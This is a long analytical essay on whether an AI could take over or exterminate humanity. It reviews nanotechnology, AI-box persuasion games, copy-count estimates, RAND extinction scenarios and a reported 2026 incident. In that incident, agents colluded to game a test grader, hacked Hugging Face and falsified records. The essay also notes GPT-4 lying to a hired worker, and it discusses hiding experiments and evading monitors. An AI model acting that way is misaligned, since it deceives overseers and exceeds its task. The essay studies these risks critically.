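Molecular nanotechnology would consist of machines built molecule by molecule, or even atom by atom. Yudkowsky uses it as his standard example of a decisive invention because living things already contain something similar. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the same online supplement, describes algae as tiny solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day. Like all cells, algae contain ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins by following genetic instructions.

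Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers could do far better than evolution, which can't plan ahead. A nerve that connects a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck and back up, about fifteen feet in total. The route was short in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors, and evolution never rerouted it as necks got longer. Proteins are also weak, because the forces that hold them in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler calculated what tiny machines made of stiffer materials could do. Robert Freitas later designed, on paper, an artificial red blood cell that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a real one of the same volume.

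These are good reasons to think that physics allows much better tiny machines than the ones in our cells, but weaker reasons to think that anyone could build them quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could, because the problem seems to them "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and they don't expect the testing to take long. They add that their case doesn't depend on this guess, since they think humanity would lose even in a world without such a powerful technology.

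The experimental record gives little support to the idea that the problem is mostly cognitive. In the early 2000s Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to sell working nanofactories by 2030. It began with what sounds like the easiest possible task, putting two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and taking the tool away. titotal, who reviewed the project's history in 2023, compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to the brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand free. In one computer simulation, the most promising tool pulled the atoms back off the surface four times out of five, but in a later, more sophisticated simulation it left them in place every time.

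Only an experiment could show which simulation was right, and the project had just one experimental team. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurry images of the surface, so they couldn't have checked whether any atoms had landed on it. They switched to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and operated a tiny mechanical switch. titotal guessed that at the current rate of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if anyone ever built them.

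That is a forecast about a handful of human researchers with little money. A superintelligence might do much better, but *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that it couldn't get a new kind of self-replicating machine right at the first attempt. It would need first-rate laboratories to carry out precise experiments, build prototypes and report in detail on how they failed. The essay considers several replies:

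- *Engineers often build a complicated circuit that works the first time.* They can do so because they know exactly how each chip behaves, and nobody has a catalogue of well-tested parts for nanomachines.
- *The AI could simulate everything, since physicists know the relevant laws.* They do, but solving the equations exactly for a large object is impossible in practice, and people have to check the usual shortcuts against experiments.
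- *The AI could use living cells, which already copy themselves.* It would still have to find out how to make them communicate and work together on complicated tasks, which would take a great deal of research.
- *The AI could hide its experiments inside harmless-looking ones.* But most of what it needs to know is so specific to nanomachines that unrelated experiments wouldn't reveal it.

The essay concludes that people could delay this technology by years if they wanted to, and could study and correct the AI in the meantime. It doesn't conclude that people would be safe, and it concedes that an AI might have easier ways to do enormous harm.

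Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the same style of argument would have failed in 2008. People told him then that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how a protein folds from its amino acid sequence, because too many weak forces act on it. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind AI system that was nowhere near superintelligent, predicted the shapes of most proteins it was tested on with high accuracy. Yudkowsky himself had expected only that a superintelligence could handle proteins chosen for being easy to predict.

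The AlphaFold example is strong evidence that a problem can be tractable even when exact simulation is not. It is weaker evidence that an AI could manage without experiments, because AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 protein structures that researchers had measured in laboratories over half a century. Nobody has a similar collection for machines that don't exist yet. Another commenter noted that AlphaFold's predictions are still uncertain for parts of many proteins, and that such errors would add up in a design that had to work the first time.

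Other readers defended Yudkowsky by arguing that a design doesn't need perfect predictions. One quoted Drexler, who points out that people built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. They made the bridges stronger than necessary. An AI could likewise include several mechanisms for each job and correct mistakes along the way. Generous margins help when the designer knows roughly what might go wrong, but they wouldn't have helped Moriarty, who couldn't see the surface he was working on.

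titotal thinks that an AI working on nanotechnology would face a dilemma. If it relied on people in laboratories, it would have to work at their pace, and if it wanted an automated laboratory, people would have to build one first, which would probably take years. One reader replied that the real question is what a million superintelligences could do in a few years with a whole country helping them, and put the chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory at about 50 percent. He admitted that he had made the number up and said that titotal was doing the same.

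Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have thought hard about how good AI will become but hardly at all about how difficult particular inventions are. It suggests picking one technology, making explicit assumptions about the number and speed of the AIs, and estimating how long they would take to develop it. Such estimates can succeed, as when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that a liquid-fuel rocket could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Nobody has done the equivalent for nanotechnology, so nobody knows how long an AI would take to gain power through it, if it could do so at all.

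### AI doing research in 2026

AI systems now do enough research for us to measure some of what the two sides disagree about. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured something close to *k* in *TasteVal*. They gave eight open-ended AI research problems to 20 AI models and 24 human experts, with at least two experts on each problem. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding AI ran every experiment on a single chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time.

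The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each problem, so it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An AI that could cut the year of waiting in the ten-year project above by a factor of 2.3 would reduce it to about five months.

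Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback, though, and results come far sooner from a chip than from a cell culture. They also found no acceleration in the models' final scores when they ignored how much computing each model had used. Those scores have doubled relative to the experts' about every 14.6 months since 2023, even though the models have recently become much quicker at reaching a good result.

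AI models do worse when they have to come up with the central idea themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, which the models had never seen, lets an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but their best effort achieved only 15 percent of the human method's improvement. The test covered only one invention, and the models might have done better on another. Still, the test is closer than TasteVal to what an AI would have to do to create a new technology.

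Two other tests suggest that choosing a good question is harder for AI than investigating one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for a human researcher. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. This weakness might matter less to an AI that already knew what it wanted to invent, though it would still have to choose which of many possible approaches to test.

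A designer who often chooses badly can make up for it by running more tests. Suppose a device needs ten new parts and each design for a part has an independent 10 percent chance of working. If the designer makes one version of each part and puts them together untested, the chance that all ten work is one in ten billion. If she tests 40 designs for each part, she has about an 86 percent chance of finding at least one that works for every part, and a laboratory could run the 400 tests at the same time. So a designer who is usually wrong may need only one round of experiments, but she still needs that round. The example makes her task easier by assuming that parts which work separately will work together.

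## Human help, human resistance and rival AIs

An AI on a server can't run those 400 tests or do any other physical work itself, so at first it has to act through people, or through machines that people have connected to it. Advocates of the capacity claim give two reasons to expect it to manage this. A very intelligent AI might persuade or pay enough people to help, and there might be so many copies of it that together they could outwork humanity. But people might notice and fight back, and so might other AIs.

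### The AI-box games

In 2002 Yudkowsky argued with people who wanted to keep any advanced AI on a sealed computer, communicating only by text, until they were sure it was safe. He thought such an AI would talk someone into releasing it. When one of them replied that nothing an AI said could change his mind, Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private online chat, with the doubter as "gatekeeper". He promised to pay $10 if he failed, and $20 in a second game against someone else.

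The players in those two games agreed on little beyond secrecy and a minimum length. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set of rules for future games. He says he had already kept to the AI player's part of them, but wishes he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's part earlier. The main rules are:

- The gatekeeper must keep talking to the AI for at least two hours. He can argue badly, drop out of character or simply keep saying no.
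- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper really decides to let the AI out. Tricking him into typing the words doesn't count, and neither does offering him real money.
- The gatekeeper can't consult friends or take time to think. If he asks for a week, the AI player can announce that a week has passed.
- Nobody reveals what the players said unless both agree.

Yudkowsky won both games. He later played three more, against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one and lost two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

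Yudkowsky's wins are surprising, since the gatekeeper only has to say no for two hours. They also support the argument that a much more intelligent AI should succeed more often than a man with a keyboard. But three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate from about 15 to 95 percent, and he did worse once the gatekeepers had a lot of money at stake. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

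In other people's games, the player acting as the AI has sometimes won and sometimes lost. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper. *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that nobody could read one and decide they would have held out. The secrecy also prevents anyone from checking why the gatekeepers gave in. The gatekeepers knew they were talking to a person, and an argument that works in a game might not work on a guard who thinks opening the door could kill his family.

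A real guard could also sleep on the decision and ask his colleagues, as one reader of the frustrated player's account pointed out. If an AI could persuade 60 percent of gatekeepers, and five of them had to agree independently to release it, it would succeed about 8 percent of the time. Their decisions might not be independent, though, because an argument that convinces one engineer may convince her whole team. The company could also limit how much the AI can say, since even a perfect persuader couldn't do much with a single letter of the alphabet.

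However, a real AI could do things that the rules forbid, such as offering a real bribe or getting help from someone who could release it without authority.

### What persuasion experiments have measured

Researchers have since run much larger tests with AI systems. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues recruited 1,242 people in the United States for an online quiz. While some answered questions, a persuader in a chat window tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either another person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers followed the AI's advice about 68 percent of the time and the human's about 60 percent. The AI's lead grew to about 10 percentage points when the persuader pushed a wrong answer.

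In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 AI models could persuade people on 707 political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Their most persuasive set-up moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, while tailoring its arguments to each listener made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

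These effects are real but fall far short of mind control. An eight-point lead over ordinary people resembles a good salesman's lead over an average one. The models tested are much weaker than those of late 2026, and the gain from special training suggests that ordinary chatbots are not close to the limit of persuasiveness. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about low stakes applies less to the quiz, where wrong answers cost participants money, though the sums were small. Nobody has tested how often an AI can persuade people to betray their employer or humanity.

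An AI might not need to persuade most people to help it. If one person in 10,000 would knowingly help, it could find 1,000 helpers by approaching ten million people. But almost ten million others would refuse, and if only one in a thousand of them complained, there would be about 10,000 complaints. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would have to approach far fewer people or conceal what it was asking them to do.

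An AI can conceal its purpose more easily if it pays people, because someone doing a small job for money doesn't need to believe in the cause. Millions of people already work for clients they have never met. In 2023 testers reported that GPT-4, with some help from them, got a freelance worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots. The model told him that it had poor eyesight. But hiring people to build and staff a factory is much harder than hiring someone for five minutes, because builders ask about permits and suppliers want to know who will pay if something goes wrong.

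### Three hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, thinks the danger doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion, or even on superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes, he asks what would happen if AIs about as capable as skilled humans worked together to overthrow humanity. He leaves aside why they would try. By "defeat" he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain us all.

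His calculation estimates how many copies of an AI could run on the machines that trained it. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the machines that trained the AI could then do enough work to run:

10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 317 million copies for a year

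Karnofsky compares this with the world's working-age population of about five billion. There would be only 6 percent as many copies, but they would work around the clock. If a human employee works 2,000 hours a year, 317 million copies would put in as many hours as 1.4 billion employees.

Both inputs come from a report by Cotra that used the human brain, among other things, to estimate how much computing a human-level AI might need. The figure for running the AI is a tenth of her central estimate. The figure for training it is about ten times the computing she expected to be available by 2036, though well within her range for what might be needed.

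The H100, the chip that many AI companies were buying in 2023, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so each copy of a skilled worker would need a quarter of a chip. Renting an H100 cost roughly $2 an hour in 2025, which puts each copy at 50 cents an hour. Running all 317 million would take about 80 million chips, $1.4 trillion a year and about 100 gigawatts of electricity, around a fifth of what the United States uses on average. Newer chips are more efficient, but this would still be one of the largest industrial projects in history.

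The number of copies also falls if the AI takes less compute to train. The table uses Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run each copy and varies only the training compute.

| Operations used in training | Copies the same computing could run for a year | Cost of running them at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 317 million | $1.4 trillion |
| 10^28 | 3.2 million | $14 billion |
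| 10^26 | 32,000 | $140 million |

Actual language models need less computing to run than he assumed, which partly offsets this. Meta published figures for its model Llama 3.1 in 2024. Training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and writing each fragment of a word takes about 8 × 10^11. At ten fragments a second, the computing used in training could run about 150,000 copies for a year. Llama is far from human-level, and recent models often do a lot of private reasoning before they act, so a useful worker might need more. But judging by figures like these, the population of a company's first human-level AI might be closer to that of a town than that of the United States.

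Karnofsky expects the population of AI copies to grow quickly, whatever its starting size. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. This makes the starting figure less important, but AIs can't rent computers that nobody has built, and people decide how many get built for as long as they run the chip factories and power stations.

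People could respond to a population of disembodied AI workers by turning off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make life harder for the AIs, but he doesn't find it very comforting. He asks us to imagine a rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as numerous as we are, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would worry about them even though they couldn't touch us. He expects the AIs to recruit people, operate robots and eventually secure places where nobody could switch them off. He also expects companies to make this easier by putting AI in charge of much of the economy, and perhaps of weapons, because it is profitable.

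Limiting the number of AIs might not be safe either, if it means leaving computers idle or using them for something else. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that escaped could copy itself onto those machines, and it would have few competitors. So limiting the number of AIs helps much more if people also control who can use large amounts of computing power.

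Karnofsky makes it more plausible that AI could eventually outnumber and outwork us, without assuming any godlike powers. But to become a fighting force, AI copies that still depend on human landlords would have to act together, keep their purpose secret while they were weak, and find enough human help before anyone responded. He guesses that there would be warning signs, but points out that revolutions have them too, and that people can start fighting very quickly when they see a chance of winning. Still, many governments have put down revolts they saw coming, so the outcome depends a lot on who is watching for the signs.

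### A world that doesn't react

Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's story about an AI called Sable assumes that hardly anyone is keeping watch. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and hundreds of companies adopt it uncritically. There are no meaningful laws about AI. When intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks, they blame human hackers. Sable then starts a plague that lasts for years, and nobody suspects an AI. Kraus finds these assumptions unrealistic for 2025 and even less believable for a future with AI as capable as Sable.

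He suggests several ways the people in the story could have made trouble for Sable. Its makers might have stopped when it began thinking in a language they couldn't read. They could also have used cheap, fast AI models to monitor its messages and memory for signs of malice. Even imperfect precautions would have many chances to work over the course of a long plan.

A takeover story only has to describe one way things could go, so it can still be useful even if a few characters are careless. But if Sable wins because nobody tests or suspects it, the story illustrates what carelessness could lead to and gives little support to the stronger claim that an AI would beat people who were trying to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their online supplement that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says such a sweeping statement would need a book of its own. There are examples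 on both sides. Many governments reacted slowly to Covid-19, but aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX around the world within days of its second crash.

### Sable and the Riemann hypothesis

One detail of the story has already come true. By the end of its training, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that mathematicians use to estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with Claude. In his announcement, quoted in *Re* (Borretti, 2026), Alpöge writes that he guided the work towards a promising combination of ideas, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

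The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers confirmed within a day that the proof was valid and proved the right statement. Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about a proof in 2050.

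Yudkowsky took the news as a warning that the same methods might soon produce something deadly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him comparing it to a private company announcing "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium", which isn't weapons-grade but is getting there. He expects the methods to work for anything people can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that progress will be fast, but considers it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act with broad independence in the real world. Williams suggests that such a model might still struggle to plan a wedding.

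The proof is strong evidence that AI can exceed humans at very hard thinking, but much weaker evidence that it would win a conflict with them. A mathematician can check a step in seconds and try again if it fails, and has no opponent trying to stop the work. Sable had to solve problems while also competing against people.

The world in which Alpöge announced his proof was more careful than Sable's, though not in every way.

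| | In the story | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Nothing serious | Companies test their own models, and a British government institute tests some of them too |
| Who can use the AI | Hundreds of companies, uncritically | Anthropic had not released the model behind the proof |
| Law | No meaningful rules | The EU has its AI Act, and California requires large developers to publish safety plans |
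| Response to an AI's cyberattack | Agencies blame human hackers | Investigators traced a major attack to AI agents and published their findings within weeks |

Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the model is unreleased. OpenAI also took precautions with GPT-6 Astra. According to SecurityWeek, the company rated Astra's hacking abilities so highly that its own policy required extra safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests designed to defeat its safeguards against hacking, up from 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through.

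Kraus is right that people test, regulate and react. But many of these precautions apply when a company releases a model, and Sable's story begins as soon as its training ends. Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from customers who might misuse it, but does much less to protect anyone from the model itself.

### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

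*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. It describes what the three researchers found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the other is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Cotra also wrote about the eight-year-old heir. The three were not paid for the assessment and studied mainly the week of 7 to 13 July.

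On 8 July OpenAI started a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. It had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. Many of these agents looked for ways to cheat, discovered that others were doing the same, and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly to work out how to fool the program that marked the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn how the marking worked, and they gained access to the company's servers.

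Nobody had organised the agents. One became a coordinator and gave out jobs, and the agents who received them often passed parts to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the group. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a sprawling hierarchy. Agents sometimes duplicated each other's work or got into conflicts, but the group did things that the investigators think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done, however long it ran.

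People were slow to notice the hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. Monitoring was also imperfect afterwards, because agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though always on a small scale. The investigators could still reconstruct most of what happened, partly because they could read the agents' reasoning, in which many agents had openly written that they were cheating.

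The attack had faded by 13 July. By then many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs, and the rest had found little that helped them. The agents were also only trying to get a good mark on a test. In the reasoning they read, the investigators found no sign that agents falsified records to deceive people rather than the marking program. The incident therefore does little to show that AIs could overpower a society, but it is good evidence that a capable company might not notice straight away if its own systems began acting together.

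### A network with nobody watching

The UK government's AI Security Institute measured hacking ability under more controlled conditions. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger security than its earlier test networks and no deliberate way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in eleven, with the twelfth stopped by an unrelated fault.

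Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model never fails. A hacker who succeeds 78 percent of the time would succeed in all twelve attempts about one time in twenty. But the change was very fast, since no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network before April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

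The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with hacking, and a mistake in setting up the test gave them a head start. The simulated company also had no security team. The last condition matters most here, because an attacker who can act conspicuously for five hours without anyone responding doesn't face the resistance that Kraus has in mind. The test is good evidence of how well the models can get past technical defences, but not of how they would cope with people trying to stop them.

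However, Hugging Face was a real company, and GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models whose agents took part in that attack, even though it could not beat Zero Energy alone. The prototype did most of the work, so the two cases aren't directly comparable. Still, real organisations may have weaknesses that a carefully built test network lacks, and hundreds of agents can look for them at once.

Defenders can use the same abilities. If an AI can search a network for weaknesses for $50, a company can have its own network searched every night. The company then has to fix the weaknesses, which usually takes longer than finding them, and it has to trust the AI with the results. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. Hospitals and small councils, which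 often run old software, may find that advice hard to follow.

### Would rival AIs check each other?

An AI that tried to take over might also have to defeat other AIs. Kraus expects that by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence, there could be billions of highly competent AI agents, many of them working for people who don't want any single system to take control. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who runs the newsletter Understanding AI, similarly expects power to stay divided among many AI systems and the people and institutions that use them.

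Yudkowsky and Soares answer that having many AIs wouldn't help, because nobody would know how to keep any of them on humanity's side, and the AIs could make deals with each other that leave us out. Karnofsky likewise thinks that a balance of power between companies or countries is no protection if the AIs on every side prefer to cooperate with each other. The outcome would then depend on how strong all the AIs together are compared with humanity. Kraus replies that aligning AI systems might be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and that alignment might not have to work perfectly to prevent widespread collusion.

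A secret conspiracy needs everyone in it to keep quiet. If 700 AIs are plotting together and each has an independent 1 percent chance of warning people, the probability that none of them does is less than one in a thousand. AIs that are only slightly loyal to humans could therefore be useful if there were enough of them.

But copies of one model don't decide independently. If one copy keeps quiet, the others probably will too, and the chance of a warning may be much closer to 1 percent than to 99.9 percent. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board after the Hugging Face attack took off, and over 90 percent of them quickly joined in. The agents realised that this was unethical and outside their task, but they joined partly to help their peers.

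Those agents, though, came from one company, faced the same kind of test and all stood to gain from cheating, so they weren't rivals. An agent from another company, whose job was to protect Hugging Face, would have had no such reason to join. The incident supports Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about collusion among similar AIs, but leaves Lee's more varied world largely untested. That world would need AIs whose goals really differ, and companies that train their models in similar ways may not produce them.

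The rivals would also need to be close enough in ability to restrain each other. A slightly weaker AI with more computers and human allies might hold off a stronger one, much as a strong amateur given an extra rook can compete with a chess engine. If one system pulled far ahead, weaker AIs could be in the same position as us. Even AIs that kept each other in check wouldn't necessarily protect people, just as two rival gangs can stop each other from taking over a town for years while both rob its shopkeepers. People would be safe only if at least one strong side cared what happened to them.

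## Killing everyone compared with taking control

Suppose an AI got past the people and rival AIs trying to stop it. Whether it could then destroy humanity depends on what "destroy" means, because killing a great many people is much easier than killing everyone.

### From catastrophe to extinction

Killing many millions of people is the easiest outcome to bring about, and humans have done it without AI. The Second World War killed at least 70 million people, about 3 percent of everyone alive at the time.

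Causing civilisation to collapse is harder, since societies can lose a large share of their people and keep going. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in about five years, but the survivors still had kings, courts and taxes. In their assessment of global risks for RAND, an American research organisation, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) treat a worldwide setback to civilisation as a separate outcome from extinction.

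Taking control irreversibly is probably even harder than killing everyone, although an AI could do it without killing anybody. The AI would have to keep a working world under its control for good, and a single successful revolt would end that control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found existing systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting attempts to shut them down.

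Killing everyone is the hardest outcome for an AI to bring about if it hasn't already taken control, but it might be fairly easy if it has, so the order of the two steps matters a great deal.

### The last few thousand people

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, argues that great destructive power isn't enough to kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the species might recover from a few thousand.

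Killing nine people in ten would leave about 820 million. To get from there to 2,000, an attacker would have to kill nine-tenths of the survivors between five and six more times. Each round would probably be harder than the last, because the people still alive would be the ones the method had failed to reach.

Some people would survive by shutting everyone else out. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa quarantined arriving ships, and nobody there died in the flu pandemic. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. Other survivors would be in submarines, at Antarctic bases or in remote mountain valleys. They would be spread over a far wider range than that of any animal people have deliberately wiped out.

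*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, who thought that the difficulty of killing nearly everyone was perhaps the most common argument there against extinction by AI. But our record of survival is only moderately reassuring. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, points out that some cataclysms in the Earth's past might have wiped us out if they had happened today.

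### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear war, disease or climate change to kill every human, and they didn't count anything less as extinction. They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

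RAND researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), they considered a government giving AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI deceiving leaders into a strike, and an AI taking control of the weapons without permission. Vermeer, one of the researchers, expects some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

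Engineered disease worried the team more. They thought it could probably be made lethal to nearly everyone, but some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to find and kill those people after the workers who kept the AI running had died. The team couldn't rule out extinction by this route or determine whether it was likely.

Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat", although the report adds that it is unclear how AI would help to cause it. The amount needed weighs less than the plastic people make in a year, but it is still an enormous amount to produce without inspectors noticing.

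In all three scenarios, the team concluded that an AI would need four things:

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough.
4. The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. But he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes halting AI development but recommends research on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. The last three would make extinction less likely no matter who tried to cause it.

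The study is less reassuring than its hypothesis suggests. Only a conclusive scenario would refute the hypothesis, so one that might well kill everyone would not. Even so, the team wrote that the climate scenario may refute it. The team also examined each threat mainly on its own, though it acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine several. A disease wouldn't have to kill everyone if the attacker had another way to kill the survivors. A small population that survived the attack might also die out in the next natural disaster.

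### What analysts can rule out

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to these three methods. It accuses RAND's team of trying to look inside the mind of something vastly smarter than they are. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, raises the possibility of a trivially easy recipe for ending humanity that people have so far been too stupid to find.

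Some history supports Nielsen's view. Someone in 1890 who used chemistry to calculate the most powerful possible bomb would have been wrong by a factor of millions, because nobody yet knew about nuclear energy.

A reader of the Observatory's reply answered that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a strategy that RAND had missed. The request is reasonable, and some limits do apply to any planner. A superintelligence can't launch warheads that don't exist. But it might be much better than analysts expect at hiding a chemical industry from inspectors. So RAND's findings about what existing weapons could do are more reliable than its judgements about what an AI could do without being caught.

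Neither kind of finding covers a weapon that nobody has thought of. To kill everyone, though, someone or something would still have to make that weapon and get it to people even in Antarctica. The atomic bomb relied on advances in theoretical physics, but the project that built it still employed more than 100,000 people.

Epoch AI suggests asking what a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could develop within a few years. A billion smarter AIs could do at least as much, so the answer would give a lower bound, as Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario does.

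### Surrender after Rotterdam

The Observatory also argues that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take over, because conquerors rarely do. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in every 7,800 Dutch people. Once an AI had similar control over humanity, it could kill people by any method, or make them kill each other, without having to hurry.

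The example supports the claim that control requires far fewer deaths than extinction, but it makes control look too easy. The bombing came after four days of fighting, and Germany already had an army in the country. An AI would first have to acquire an equivalent force of recruits, hired workers or machines.

The Dutch also got their country back five years later, because foreign armies drove the Germans out. If an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no foreign armies to drive it out. The AI could then take decades to search for the isolated communities that RAND's team expected to survive.

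### When both sides lose

AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict, so making the other side lose isn't enough to win. *The AI apocalypse myth* says that AIs that exterminated humans would be committing "mass suicide". If everyone died tomorrow, the AI would soon stop working too, because power stations need operators and spare parts. The chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few companies able to carry out each step.

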